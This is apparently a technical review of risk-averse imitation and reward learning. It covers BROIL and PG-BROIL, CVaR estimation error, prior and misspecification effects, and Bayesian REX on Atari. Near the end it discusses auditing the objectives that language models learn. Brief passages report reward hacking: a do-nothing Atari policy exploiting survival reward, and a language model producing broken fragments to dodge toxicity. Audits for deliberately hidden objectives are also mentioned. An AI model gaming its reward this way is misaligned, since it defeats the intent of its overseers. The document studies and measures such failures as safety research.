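Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), the 2020 method of Brown and colleagues, searches all policies instead of a list. It describes a policy by its occupancies. The occupancy $u(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The policy's return under reward function $R_i$ is then a weighted sum, and its loss is

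$$Z_i(u) = -\sum_{s,a} R_i(s,a)\,u(s,a).$$

Written for losses instead of returns, BROIL solves

$$\min_{u,\,t,\,z}\ \ \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N Z_i(u) + (1-\lambda)\left[t + \frac{1}{N(1-\alpha)}\sum_{i=1}^N z_i\right]$$

subject to $z_i \ge Z_i(u) - t$, $z_i \ge 0$, $u \ge 0$ and, for every state $s$,

$$\sum_a u(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,u(s',a').$$

The last condition makes visits to a state equal the probability $p_0(s)$ of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. At the optimum, each $z_i$ that affects the objective equals the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold $t$, so the square bracket is the sample CVaR. Dividing $u(s,a)$ by the total occupancy of state $s$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ there. The objective and constraints are linear in the unknowns, so standard software solves the problem quickly. A world with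 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop. Optimising VaR instead is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general.

The weight λ balances the mean against the tail, so the program minimises only the mean loss at λ = 1 and only the CVaR at λ = 0. Adding the demonstrator's return under $R_i$ to $Z_i$ measures loss relative to the demonstrator. Regret can also be used, because the best achievable return under $R_i$ does not depend on $u$, but it requires first solving one planning problem per hypothesis.

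Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a machine that passes through four stages of ageing. At each stage, the policy either replaces parts or does nothing. Doing nothing has a low expected cost, but the tail of possible costs grows as the machine ages. Because there were no demonstrations, they drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior, and they set α = 0.99. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced parts. With λ = 0, it sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages and always did in the fourth. Intermediate weights greatly improved CVaR while slightly reducing expected return.

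At α = 0.99, about 20 of the 2,000 reward functions determine the CVaR term. The paper doesn't describe scoring the resulting policies on a fresh sample, so its CVaR values probably have some of the optimistic bias described above. The bias is likely modest because the policy has only four free parameters, one replacement probability per stage.

A second experiment used one demonstration in a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator showed some preference for white, but the demonstration did not show how bad red cells are. It also did not cover the top right of the grid, so it left open whether to cut through red cells from there. Brown and colleagues ran BROIL on 2,000 posterior draws at α = 0.95 and compared it with two earlier methods by plotting returns under posterior samples. If those were the same samples BROIL had optimised on, the comparison would favour BROIL, but probably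 not by much. The reward has two weights, normalized to length 1, so every hypothesis is a point on a circle, which 2,000 draws cover densely. With λ = 0, the policy depended on the choice of loss. Minimising the tail risk of the policy's own return produced a shortcut through a red cell, while minimising tail risk relative to the demonstrator produced a policy that avoided red completely.

### PG-BROIL: the same objective for neural networks

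BROIL needs a list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed and colleagues removed both requirements with PG-BROIL, which trains a neural-network policy using policy gradients. This method makes actions more likely when they led to better results than expected. Each update has four steps.

1. Run the current policy and record the rollouts.
2. Score the same rollouts under all N reward hypotheses.
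3. Find the VaR of the resulting losses.
4. Make an action more or less likely according to a weighted sum of its advantages, where the advantage under $R_i$ is how much better the action is than the policy's average under that reward function.

With equally probable hypotheses, the weight on $R_i$ is proportional to

$$\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}\{Z_i \ge \text{VaR}\},$$

where the last factor is 1 for hypotheses in the tail and 0 for the rest. At α = 0.99 and λ = 0.5, a tail hypothesis counts 101 times as much as any other, so about 20 of 2,000 hypotheses supply half the total weight. The tail changes as the policy improves, but the list of hypotheses stays the same. The rollouts are new at each update, so luck in the rollouts tends to average out over training, whereas gaps in the list of hypotheses do not.

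Some of the experiments avoid this problem because the list is the whole distribution. In a navigation task, the penalty for crossing a grey region had five possible values with known probabilities, so a policy's CVaR over the list was its true CVaR, apart from rollout noise. The policy learned at λ = 0 had a worse mean and a worse CVaR than the one learned at λ = 0.2. Javed and colleagues attribute such instability to excessive focus on the tail, and suspect that the jump in the weights at VaR contributes to it. But a smoother risk measure gave similar results.

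Other experiments inferred a posterior from a few preferences and measured performance on the real task. After learning from three comparisons, a simulated trash-collecting robot picked up 8.4 pieces per episode with PG-BROIL, against 3.4 with the best of five other methods, and almost never entered the forbidden region. Testing on the real task avoids scoring a policy on the hypotheses used to train it, but the paper reports results for the best value of λ, here 0.8, which is a milder form of selection. The choice of λ can't explain the gap, because the standard deviation across ten random seeds was 0.5. But each task has one true reward function, so the result doesn't measure the tail of performance across hypotheses.

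### How the error grows with the number of choices

A uniform bound holds for every candidate at once, so it remains valid whichever one the optimiser picks. For a finite list of H policies, Mulumudi and colleagues bound how much worse the chosen policy's true CVaR is than the best available. When the average squared loss is at most $M$, the bound with confidence 1 − δ is

$$\frac{4\sqrt{M}}{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4H/\delta)}{N}}.$$

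For 100 policies with the Pareto test distribution, N = 2,000 and 95% confidence, this is about 60, far above the true CVaR of 10.5. Its slow growth is more useful than its size, since going from 100 policies to a million raises it by only 42%.

For an unlimited set of policies, the logarithm becomes $d\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)$. The pseudo-dimension $d$ is the largest number of hypotheses on which the policies can achieve every combination of good and bad results. With Bayesian REX, $d$ is at most 64 regardless of the policy network's size, because the network affects the losses only through 64 feature totals. The logarithmic term still rises from 9 to about 490, which makes the bound roughly seven times as large if the constants are equal.

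The margin in Mhammedi and colleagues' bound instead grows with how far the data move the choice of policy, measured as the KL divergence of the final distribution over policies from one fixed in advance. At N = 2,000 and α = 0.99, each unit of divergence adds at least 0.27 times the maximum loss. Picking one of 100 policies that had equal weight in the initial distribution gives a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6. This adds at least 1.24 times the maximum loss to a bound that was already uninformative.

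Portfolio theory gives more realistic numbers. A portfolio's return is linear in its weights, just as a policy's return is linear in its feature totals. In *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015) calculated how far a portfolio that minimises the sample CVaR falls short of the true optimum when returns are independent and normal. At α = 0.975, keeping the true CVaR within 5% of the optimum requires 72 observations per asset. The optimisation breaks down below about two observations per asset. The true CVaR of the chosen portfolio then grows without limit, while its sample CVaR falls to zero.

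A large-sample calculation reproduces the figure of 72 and gives about 137 draws per free number for α = 0.99. At that sample size, the portfolio is truly 5% worse than the optimum but looks about 5% better on the sample. By the same calculation, the machine-replacement study, with 500 draws per free number, had an error under 2% in each direction, although its costs have heavier tails than a normal distribution. Optimising over 64 feature totals would take about 8,800 independent draws. If a Bayesian REX chain of 200,000 steps is equivalent to only about 80 independent draws, it provides close to one per feature. Feature totals are bounded, unlike portfolios with unlimited short positions, so the true CVaR could not diverge, but the sample CVaR would be a very unreliable estimate of it.

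*Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) shows the same dependence on size in problems that require a constraint to hold with a given probability. In one family of problems at the 99% level, CVaR solutions based on 1,000 sampled scenarios met the requirement in every small instance, 85% of medium ones and 35% of large ones. With 10,000 scenarios, they met it in every instance.

### Portfolios that look safer than they are

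In *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009) measured the optimism directly by simulating monthly returns for five stock indices, finding the portfolio with the smallest sample CVaR and computing its true CVaR. Returns were normal in one market, while in another all five assets had a 5% chance each month of a shared power-law loss, with the same tail index of 0.4 as the Pareto test distribution. The ranges cover 50 simulated datasets.

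| Market | Months of data | CVaR on the sample | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 1.7–3.8% | 4.7–7.2% |
| Normal | 400 | 3.8–5.0% | 4.6–5.6% |
| Power-law shocks | 50 | 2.6–6.9% | 10.4–27.6% |
| Power-law shocks | 400 | 5.6–9.5% | 9.9–11.8% |

In three of the four rows, the most pessimistic sample estimate is below the smallest true value. In the normal market, the sample CVaR was only slightly low for portfolios picked without optimising, so most of the gap in that market comes from the optimisation. The published version, *Conditional value‐at‐risk in portfolio optimization* (2011), likewise concludes that optimisation magnifies estimation errors and that heavier tails make the problem worse.

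Minimising the variance, which is easier to estimate, often gave a smaller true CVaR than minimising the CVaR. With 200 months of normal returns, the minimum-variance portfolios had true CVaRs of 4.6% to 4.8%, compared with 4.7% to 6.6% for the minimum-CVaR portfolios. The ranking reversed with power-law shocks and 400 months of returns. Giving weight to the mean in BROIL is a similar compromise, since the mean loss is much easier to estimate than the tail, but it also reduces the weight on the tail.

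### When one draw changes the choice

In the original delivery example at α = 0.9, the long route has a CVaR of 2 and the short route 5.4. In a sample of 100 hypotheses, each draw with the high trampling penalty adds 1.8 to the short route's CVaR. The short route therefore looks better whenever the sample contains at most one such draw, which happens 19% of the time. In 37% of samples there are one or two such draws, so changing a single draw can reverse the decision.

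Mulumudi and colleagues prove that heavy tails can make such reversals unavoidable. In their construction, candidates A and B both have zero loss under slightly more than a share α of the distribution. B's other losses are slightly larger than A's, except that when A's loss is between N and 2N, B's is smaller by a fixed multiple of N. A's loss is in that range so rarely that A has the smaller true CVaR by a clear margin. But if exactly one draw in the sample puts A's loss there, B looks better, and removing that draw makes A look better again.

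If the average of $Z^p$ is finite only up to some $p$ between 1 and 2, the probability of such a sample is at least a constant times $N^{1-p}/(\ln N)^2$. For $p = 1.5$ and $N = 2{,}000$, this lower bound is the constant divided by about 2,600. The theorem also limits the probability to not much more than $N^{1-p}$ when the margin is fixed. The example is artificial because B's losses change with the sample size, and the reversal is rare. The delivery robot's reversals are far more common because its sample is small, not because its tail is heavy.

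A developer who repeats the whole procedure faces an additional risk, because an unlucky sample can produce a bad policy. Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, therefore take the CVaR over the sample and the outcome together. In the delivery example with 100 draws, choosing by sample CVaR gives policies with an average CVaR of 2.66. If the true reward function is a further independent draw from the posterior, the CVaR over samples and reward functions together is 2.93. This exceeds the best possible value of 2 by 0.93, of which 0.66 comes from sometimes choosing the worse route and 0.27 from the extra tail risk of not knowing which sample one will get. In Besbes and Rieger's numerical examples, this extra tail risk accounts for about 74% to 97% of the excess. Unlike the winner's curse, it is a difference between true risks, so a less biased estimate of one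 chosen policy's risk doesn't remove it.

### Steadier objectives

Truncation caps the largest losses so that no single draw dominates the choice of policy. Mulumudi and colleagues set the cap at $\sqrt{MN}$ when the second moment is bounded, which is 100 for the Pareto distribution at N = 2,000. This cap lowers the true CVaR by only 0.07, but it rarely changes anything because just 2% of samples contain a loss that large. A lower cap would stabilize the choice in more samples but understate the harm more.

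Mulumudi and colleagues also analyse a median-of-means method, which divides the sample into blocks, computes a truncated CVaR objective in each and takes the median. They say it cannot be implemented directly in high dimensions. The method tolerates a share of corrupted draws, such as losses from a planner that failed. But a harmful group with a probability of 0.1% supplies only about two of 2,000 draws. These fall in at most two of ten blocks, so they have little effect on the median, just as corrupted draws would.

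Distributionally robust objectives minimise the worst CVaR over distributions near the sample. CVaR is itself a worst case of this kind. The dual formula used by Mhammedi and colleagues defines it as the largest weighted average loss when no hypothesis may have more than 1/(1 − α) times its original weight. With 2,000 equally weighted hypotheses and α = 0.99, each can have at most 5% of the total weight. Optimising at a higher α than the reported one adds caution but leaves fewer draws in the tail.

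A Wasserstein allowance of δ, measured on the losses, adds δ/(1 − α) to every policy's CVaR and so cannot change which policy wins. Measuring the distance between reward weights does change the choice. For a linear reward, the worst case adds at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\alpha}\,\lVert \Phi_{\text{policy}} - \Phi_{\text{reference}} \rVert$$

to the CVaR of the shortfall relative to a reference policy. Using this as a penalty keeps the policy close to the reference in its feature totals, which limits how far it can exploit gaps in the sample. It also rules out improvements that require very different behaviour, and the sample does not determine δ.

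### Fresh hypotheses for the final estimate

The most direct remedy is to choose the policy with one sample and score it on another. The chosen policy doesn't depend on the second sample, so the earlier results for fixed policies apply. In the example with 100 separate harmful groups, 2,000 fresh draws have an 86% chance of including a hypothesis from the chosen policy's group.

One can also keep the threshold $t$ from the first sample and compute

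$$t + \frac{1}{N(1-\alpha)}\sum_{i=1}^N (Z_i - t)_+$$

on the fresh one. Since $t$ no longer adapts to the sample, this averages to the true CVaR or slightly more, whereas the plug-in estimate averages slightly less. The optimised value from the first sample is still useful, because on average it is at or below the best CVaR that any policy could achieve. If the two values are close, a better search or more draws could improve the policy only a little.

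The fresh hypotheses should come from separate chains, because assigning alternate draws from one slowly mixing chain to the two samples would make them nearly identical. The rollouts should also be new, because the search favours policies that were lucky in their rollouts as well. With Bayesian REX, this takes little computation unless the loss is regret.

Using a fresh sample to choose between policies reintroduces selection bias. In the exponential case, the bias from picking the best of five finalists can reach about 0.37. If no more draws are available, splitting the 2,000 draws in half raises the standard error from 0.32 to 0.45 and leaves only ten tail draws for choosing the policy.

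If the list of policies is fixed before sampling, one can instead use a single sample for all of them and require higher confidence in each policy's bound. Bounding every policy's 0.99-VaR by its largest sampled loss, with 95% confidence overall, takes 299 independent draws for one policy, 757 for 100 policies and 1,673 for a million. This method bounds only VaR, and it doesn't apply to a continuous search like BROIL's.

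Small ensembles leave very few reward models to hold out for testing. If a policy is trained on four reward models, testing it on a fifth gives only one new loss. Even if the five were independent posterior draws, that loss would have only a 1% chance of coming from the worst 1%.

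## What more samples cannot correct

New reward samples come from the same posterior as the old ones, so they cannot correct errors in the posterior itself. Researchers look for such errors by running experiments in which they know the true reward function and can check whether a bound held.

### Coverage in 200 grid worlds

Brown and Niekum generated 200 random nine-by-nine grid worlds in which each square had one of eight terrain types. For each world, they sampled the weights of the true reward function uniformly from the normalized set. The demonstrator followed the best policy for that function, and they set the trust parameter $c$ to 100 because the demonstrations contained no mistakes. They then checked whether the true regret in each world was below their 95% confidence bound on VaR.

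One version of the experiment scored policies from the Projection algorithm, an earlier method that imitates a demonstrator by matching its feature totals. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire had already proved a Hoeffding-style bound for this algorithm. The bound depends on the number of demonstrations but not on their content.

| Average upper bound on regret | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | How often it held |
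|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95-VaR | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 0.99-VaR | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Hoeffding-style | 142.6 | 63.8 | 47.5 | 100% |

The Hoeffding-style bound on regret falls to 0.94 only after 23,146 demonstrations. Regret in these worlds cannot exceed 10 because the discount factor is 0.9, so the bound is uninformative with fewer than about 200 demonstrations.

The comparison slightly favors the VaR bounds. The Hoeffding-style bound holds for any reward function that is a weighted sum of the features, while the VaR bounds also need the right prior and a reasonable model of the demonstrator. The experiment had both, with a uniform prior that matched how the researchers picked the true weights. Some of the improvement from 142.6 to 0.94 therefore comes from assumptions that the experiment was designed to satisfy.

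The VaR bounds also compared well with the worst-case bound that puts all the reward weight on one feature, which always held but was much looser. To test worse policies, Brown and Niekum changed the action to a wrong one in up to 64 of the 81 squares. With one demonstration, every bound except the 0.99-VaR held less often as the policy got worse, but with nine demonstrations the VaR bounds held more than 95% of the time. The results for bad policies matter most here, because a misaligned policy may be far from optimal.

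These success rates are about what a correct posterior should give. With 495 draws, the bound on the 0.95-VaR is the 478th smallest loss, which should exceed the true regret in 96% of trials. The bound on the 0.99-VaR should exceed it in 99.6%. But a failure rate of 1.5% could still produce 200 worlds without a failure, and that rate is larger than the 1% tail beyond the 0.99-VaR.

Coverage was also good in other simulations where the model fit. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) reports that 95% intervals for a learned reward function had close to 95% coverage in simulated data. However, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that an interval can have the right coverage on average across all inputs and still be unreliable for particular ones. Similarly, a bound that holds in 98% of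 worlds could fail in every world with a certain layout.

The driving simulator also had a third policy, which stayed on the road but ignored traffic and averaged 13.65 collisions. It had the best worst-case bound of the three, at 1.93. Its 0.95-VaR bound of 1.09 correctly ranked it between the safe policy and the one that aimed at other cars, but was surprisingly close to the safe policy's 0.85.

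### An overconfident model of the demonstrator

When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time, the bounds were accurate at $c = 10$ but often too low at $c = 50$. The likelihood formula explains the difference. With four possible actions, a random choice leads to any particular wrong action 5% of the time. If that action lowers the return by 0.5, the model makes it $e^{-5}$ times as probable as the best action at $c = 10$, or about 1 in 150. At $c = 50$ the ratio is $e^{-25}$, or about 1 in 70 billion, so the chain moves away from the true reward function and toward functions under which the mistake was nearly optimal.

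*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same kind of bound to judge whether a robot has seen enough demonstrations. If $c$ is too high, the robot could stop asking for more too early.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies how wrong the inferred reward function can be even when the demonstrator's entire policy is available. In that setting a wrong $c$ does no harm by itself, because rescaling the reward function compensates for it. This doesn't apply to the grid-world bounds, because the demonstrator's random mistakes did not follow the assumed formula, and because normalization fixes the scale of the weights, which rules out that rescaling.

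A wrong discount factor can do much more damage. If the analyst assumes $\gamma_1$, potential shaping with any function $\Phi$ leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. But if the true discount factor is $\gamma_2$, the shaping term becomes

$$\gamma_1\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma_2\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,\Phi(s').$$

The bracket is harmless, but the last term creates an incentive to reach some states rather than others. However close the two discount factors are, a large enough $\Phi$ makes this incentive outweigh the original reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a good inference is not guaranteed, however small the error in the discount factor. Their distance between reward functions runs from 0 to 1, and the guarantee fails for every tolerance below 0.5, where a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardized functions. They prove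 the same for errors in the model of the environment.

These worst-case results depend on the hypotheses including very large shaping terms. Limiting the hypotheses to reward functions with a handful of bounded weights may exclude those terms. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the reward functions in this way, but caution that the set must still contain the true one.

Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that one data set cannot determine both a person's reward function and how they act on it, even if one favours simple explanations. Some of the evidence about how the demonstrator makes mistakes therefore has to come from outside that data set.

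### The policy that does nothing

The Atari experiments with Bayesian REX show how a posterior can fail on a harder problem. For each game, Brown and colleagues evaluated four agents of increasing skill and a policy that never acts. In some games, this policy survives until the emulator stops after about 100,000 steps. They suspected that it would exploit any reward function that gave a little reward for each step survived.

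They reported the mean return over the posterior and the 5th percentile, which is the VaR at 0.95 with the sign reversed.

| Game and policy | True score | Mean return | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, most skilled of the four agents | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout, most skilled of the four agents | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout, learned policy | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
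| Breakout, does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Seaquest, most skilled of the four agents | 888 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest, does nothing | 0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |

In Beam Rider, the 5th percentile worked as intended. Doing nothing had the highest mean return in the table for that game, but the 5th percentile showed that it was by far the riskiest policy.

In Breakout, a policy trained on the most probable reward function scored 401 but looked much riskier than doing nothing. The best demonstration scored only 32, so no demonstration showed what happens when a player reaches the upper layers of bricks, and under the posterior, hitting them could still be bad. The risk estimate was wrong about the policy but reasonable given the evidence. Brown and colleagues then added one run of the learned policy, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one run of the do-nothing policy, ranked below them.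 The 5th percentile changed to 289.1 for the learned policy and −13.5 for the do-nothing policy.

In Seaquest, the lower tail failed to show that doing nothing was a bad policy. Its 5th-percentile return was more than 30 times that of the most skilled agent. Adding a single 3,000-step segment of doing nothing, ranked last, lowered that return to −578.2. The fix was easy because the researchers already knew which policy to worry about.

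### Why a longer chain would not have helped

Dividing the mean return by the number of steps explains the Seaquest result. The most skilled agent earned 55.8 over 2,264.5 steps, or 0.025 per step. The do-nothing policy earned 2,471.6 over 99,994 steps, which is also 0.025 per step. On average, the sampled reward functions gave as much reward per step for surviving as for playing. This is an example of the identifiability problem. If better demonstrations also last longer, preferences between them do not show which of the two matters. In Beam Rider, by contrast, the agent earned 0.019 per step and the do-nothing policy earned 0.001.

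Sampling error could hardly explain the difference. About 490 of the chain's 9,750 draws were below the 5th percentile. Even if slow mixing made them only as informative as 80 independent draws, sampling error would have to shift the percentile by more than 800 to make doing nothing look as bad as it was. If the returns were roughly normal, the 1st percentile would still be about 170, far above the 5th percentile for any of the four agents. The average of the worst 1% would be about −170, so CVaR at 0.99 might have revealed the problem, but that depends on the shape of a tail that nobody measured.

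A comparison with an ensemble supports the same conclusion. Brown and colleagues trained five reward networks with different features on the same demonstrations, and these rated doing nothing as the worst policy in all five games. This included Seaquest, where 200,000 steps with one set of features had not produced this result. The ensemble was not better overall, though, and in Seaquest it also rated the least skilled agent above the three others.

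Even over runs of equal length, the 5th percentile ranked two Beam Rider policies in the wrong order. The policy that scored 649 had a 5th percentile of 38.1, while the one that scored 2,135 had 19.5. In Space Invaders, a human player who hid behind a barrier without shooting scored nothing but had a better 5th percentile than one who scored 315. Comparing only the first 600 steps put those two players in the right order.

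The features limit which reward functions can be sampled, however many are drawn. When Brown and colleagues learned features without using the rankings, their policies for the Atari game Enduro scored 0, compared with more than 470 when they learned the features from the rankings alone. They note that their safety bounds also depend on good features and accurate preferences, and they leave detecting a missing feature to future work.

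### Where the prior decides

Because the delivery robot's demonstrations never involve flower beds, the probability $q$ of the high trampling cost comes entirely from the prior. At α = 0.9, the short route's CVaR is

$$\frac{18q}{0.1} = 180q$$

for $q$ up to 10%, and the long route's is 2. The robot should therefore take the short route if $q$ is below 1.1% and the long route otherwise. A million draws would estimate $180q$ almost perfectly, but they contain no evidence about $q$.

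Brown and Niekum used a uniform prior throughout and left the effect of other priors to future work. Bayesian REX uses a prior that rules out any reward function giving the lowest-ranked demonstration a negative return. Adding the same amount to every return changes no preference, so Brown and colleagues describe this prior as merely shifting the range of returns. However, adding a constant to the reward at each step adds more to the return of longer runs. The prior may therefore favour functions that reward survival, which would make the do-nothing policy look better. The prior's effect on the Seaquest result is unknown.

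A flat prior over more features is not neutral either. If $d$ absolute weights sum to 1 and the prior is uniform, the probability that a given feature has more than half the total weight is

$$0.5^{\,d-1}.$$

With the driving simulator's six features, the prior assigns 3.1% probability to hypotheses in which collisions matter more than everything else combined, so these hypotheses can make up the entire worst 1%. With 60 features, their probability is about $10^{-18}$, which is effectively zero. Adding features to make an assessment more thorough can therefore hide losses that the smaller model included. A prior that assigns more probability to hypotheses with a few dominant features avoids this, but how much more to assign is another judgement.

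### A 1% chance that the truth is missing

Suppose there is a probability ε that the true reward function lies outside the set of hypotheses, and that the loss is then $m$, which is worse than nearly everything inside the set. If ε is at most 1 − α, the full CVaR is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{\varepsilon\,m + (1-\alpha-\varepsilon)\,A}{1-\alpha},$$

where $A$ is the average loss over the sampled hypotheses that fill the rest of the tail. At α = 0.99 and ε = 1%, the second term vanishes. The omitted hypotheses fill the whole tail, and no sampled loss affects the answer.

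The table uses the exponential test distribution for losses inside the set and $m$ = 20.

| Probability that the truth is missing | CVaR at 0.9 | CVaR at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| 0.5% | 4.2 | 13.1 |
| 1% | 5.1 | 20.0 |

There is some reason to expect large losses under the omitted hypotheses, because a developer who has not thought of a feature has also not trained the policy to respect it. In the driving simulator, a policy trained without a tailgating penalty has no incentive to keep its distance. Leaving hypotheses out would make no difference if their losses followed the same distribution as the others.

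Nobody can calculate the 1% from the posterior, which assigns these hypotheses zero probability. One could estimate it from a record of similar tasks in which the true reward function later became clear. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% would take 299 independent tasks that resemble the new one, with no failures. Without such a record, 1% seems a modest allowance for a reward model of human goals.

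A lower α makes the estimate less sensitive to omitted hypotheses. At α = 0.9, they fill only a tenth of the tail. The choice of α should therefore depend on how much one trusts the set of hypotheses as well as how many samples one can draw.

### Ways to reduce the dependence

Sensitivity analysis over priors takes little computation. An analyst can reweight the existing draws by the ratio of a new prior to the old one and recompute CVaR, as long as the weights remain well behaved. There is also a simple worst case. If the posterior could understate the probability of any set of hypotheses by up to a factor of $k$, the largest possible CVaR at level α is the original CVaR at level

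$$1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{k}.$$

For $k$ = 10, this turns CVaR at 0.99 into CVaR at 0.999, which raises the exponential value from 5.6 to 7.9 and the Pareto value from 10.5 to 26.4. The bound doesn't protect against omitted hypotheses, because their probability is zero and remains zero when multiplied by ten. For those, one can report CVaR for several values of ε and the largest loss considered possible, as in the table above.

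*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) recommends a similar approach for language models. It proposes describing the whole set of reward functions consistent with a model's behaviour and using sensitivity analysis to bound the probability of harmful actions in new conditions. Like any set-based method, this can give very wide bounds if the set is large.

Asking better questions can shrink the set. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe in *Asking Smarter Questions* that people teaching a robot attend to only some features. The posterior can then give high probability to wrong conclusions about the features they neglect. Their method sorts the features into three groups and edits the posterior before asking the person anything.

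- For features that the person taught well, it keeps the posterior.
- For neglected features, it replaces the posterior with a flat distribution.
- For features that a language model judges irrelevant to the task, it concentrates the weights near zero.

The robot then chooses the pairs of movements whose comparison should be most informative and tells the person which features to focus on. In simulation, the edited prior improved on standard active learning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

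Flattening the distribution for neglected features also makes sense for tail estimation, because it restores hypotheses that had too little probability in the faulty posterior. Pushing the "irrelevant" weights toward zero has the opposite effect. If the language model wrongly labels a feature irrelevant, the worst hypotheses about that feature nearly vanish from the sample. The method also assumes a list of candidate features, so it cannot account for features missing from that list.

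The added rankings in Breakout and Seaquest suggest a more direct way to choose questions, which is to search for policies with high predicted returns and strange behaviour and show them to a person. Nobody has to guess the missing feature in advance, but the person has to recognise the behaviour as bad, and the features have to be able to represent the difference.

### Auditing the objectives of language models

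*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025; presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026) uses Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to infer what objective a language model has learned and how uncertain that inference is.

Models were first trained to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so the true objective was available for comparison. For each prompt, a response from the trained model was paired with one from the original model and treated as the preferred response. The inferred reward was a weighted sum of fixed features from the model's internal states. The weights had a normal prior, and their posterior was approximated with independent normal distributions, one for each weight.

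The data came in five rounds, with each round's posterior serving as the next round's prior. For Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, the inferred reward scored the correct response higher in about 75% of pairs. Bou and colleagues then used the posterior's average reward function to train the original model. After one round of data, this training led to reward hacking, and the model produced broken fragments of text that avoided toxic words by saying almost nothing. From the second round on, the trained model wrote fluently, and toxicity fell about as much as it did when training used the true classifier.

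The main measure of uncertainty is the logarithm of the determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which falls as the posterior narrows. It was −196 with one round of inference and −897 with five, although accuracy was almost the same. Bou and colleagues interpret the drop as a large reduction in ambiguity. However, Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so any extra narrowing on the same data would come from the approximation. The change also looks smaller per feature. The model's internal states have 2,048 dimensions, so if each is one feature, the typical variance per weight fell from about 0.91 to 0.65. A narrower posterior is also not necessarily more accurate, as the noisy grid worlds showed.

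The independence assumption is a particular problem for estimating a tail. Suppose two weights each have a prior variance of 1, and the data measure their sum with an error variance of 1/99 but give no information about their difference. The true standard deviation of the difference is then 1.41, but the approximation gives 0.14, which is ten times too small. The weights on survival and skilful play in Seaquest are such a pair. The approximation would greatly understate the worst-case loss of a policy that exploits the difference between two such features.

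The diagnostics for unfamiliar inputs look more useful. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance of the inferred reward distinguished affected responses from clean ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier's own output scored below 0.6. The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a measure of how far a response's features were from the training data, but this is less informative than it seems. For a linear reward with independent weights, the variance is a sum of squared features, each multiplied by the variance of its weight, so it rises with distance almost automatically.

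Bou and colleagues also tested the method on helpfulness, where the inferred reward agreed with about 73% of preferences for both a one-billion- and an eight-billion-parameter model. The limitations they list are the linear reward, the fixed features and the use of a classifier as the true objective. The eight-billion-parameter model was their largest, and it is small by current standards.

The evaluation measured accuracy, calibration and variance, but the method could be extended to worst-case loss without sampling. With a linear reward and a normal posterior, a policy's shortfall relative to a reference policy is also normal, so its CVaR at 0.99 can be calculated exactly, as the mean plus about 2.67 standard deviations. This would eliminate the error from having too few draws, but not the errors from the features, the prior, the model of preferences or the independence assumption.

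*IR³* (2026) reconstructs the implicit reward of a language model trained on human feedback as a separate network, then searches that network for features associated with reward hacking. *LocusRL* (2026) groups it with the Alignment Auditor and with audits for objectives that developers have deliberately hidden in a model. Examining the features could help with omitted hypotheses by revealing one that nobody thought to include. But a single reconstructed reward function has no tail, so a worst-case estimate still requires a distribution over alternative reward functions.
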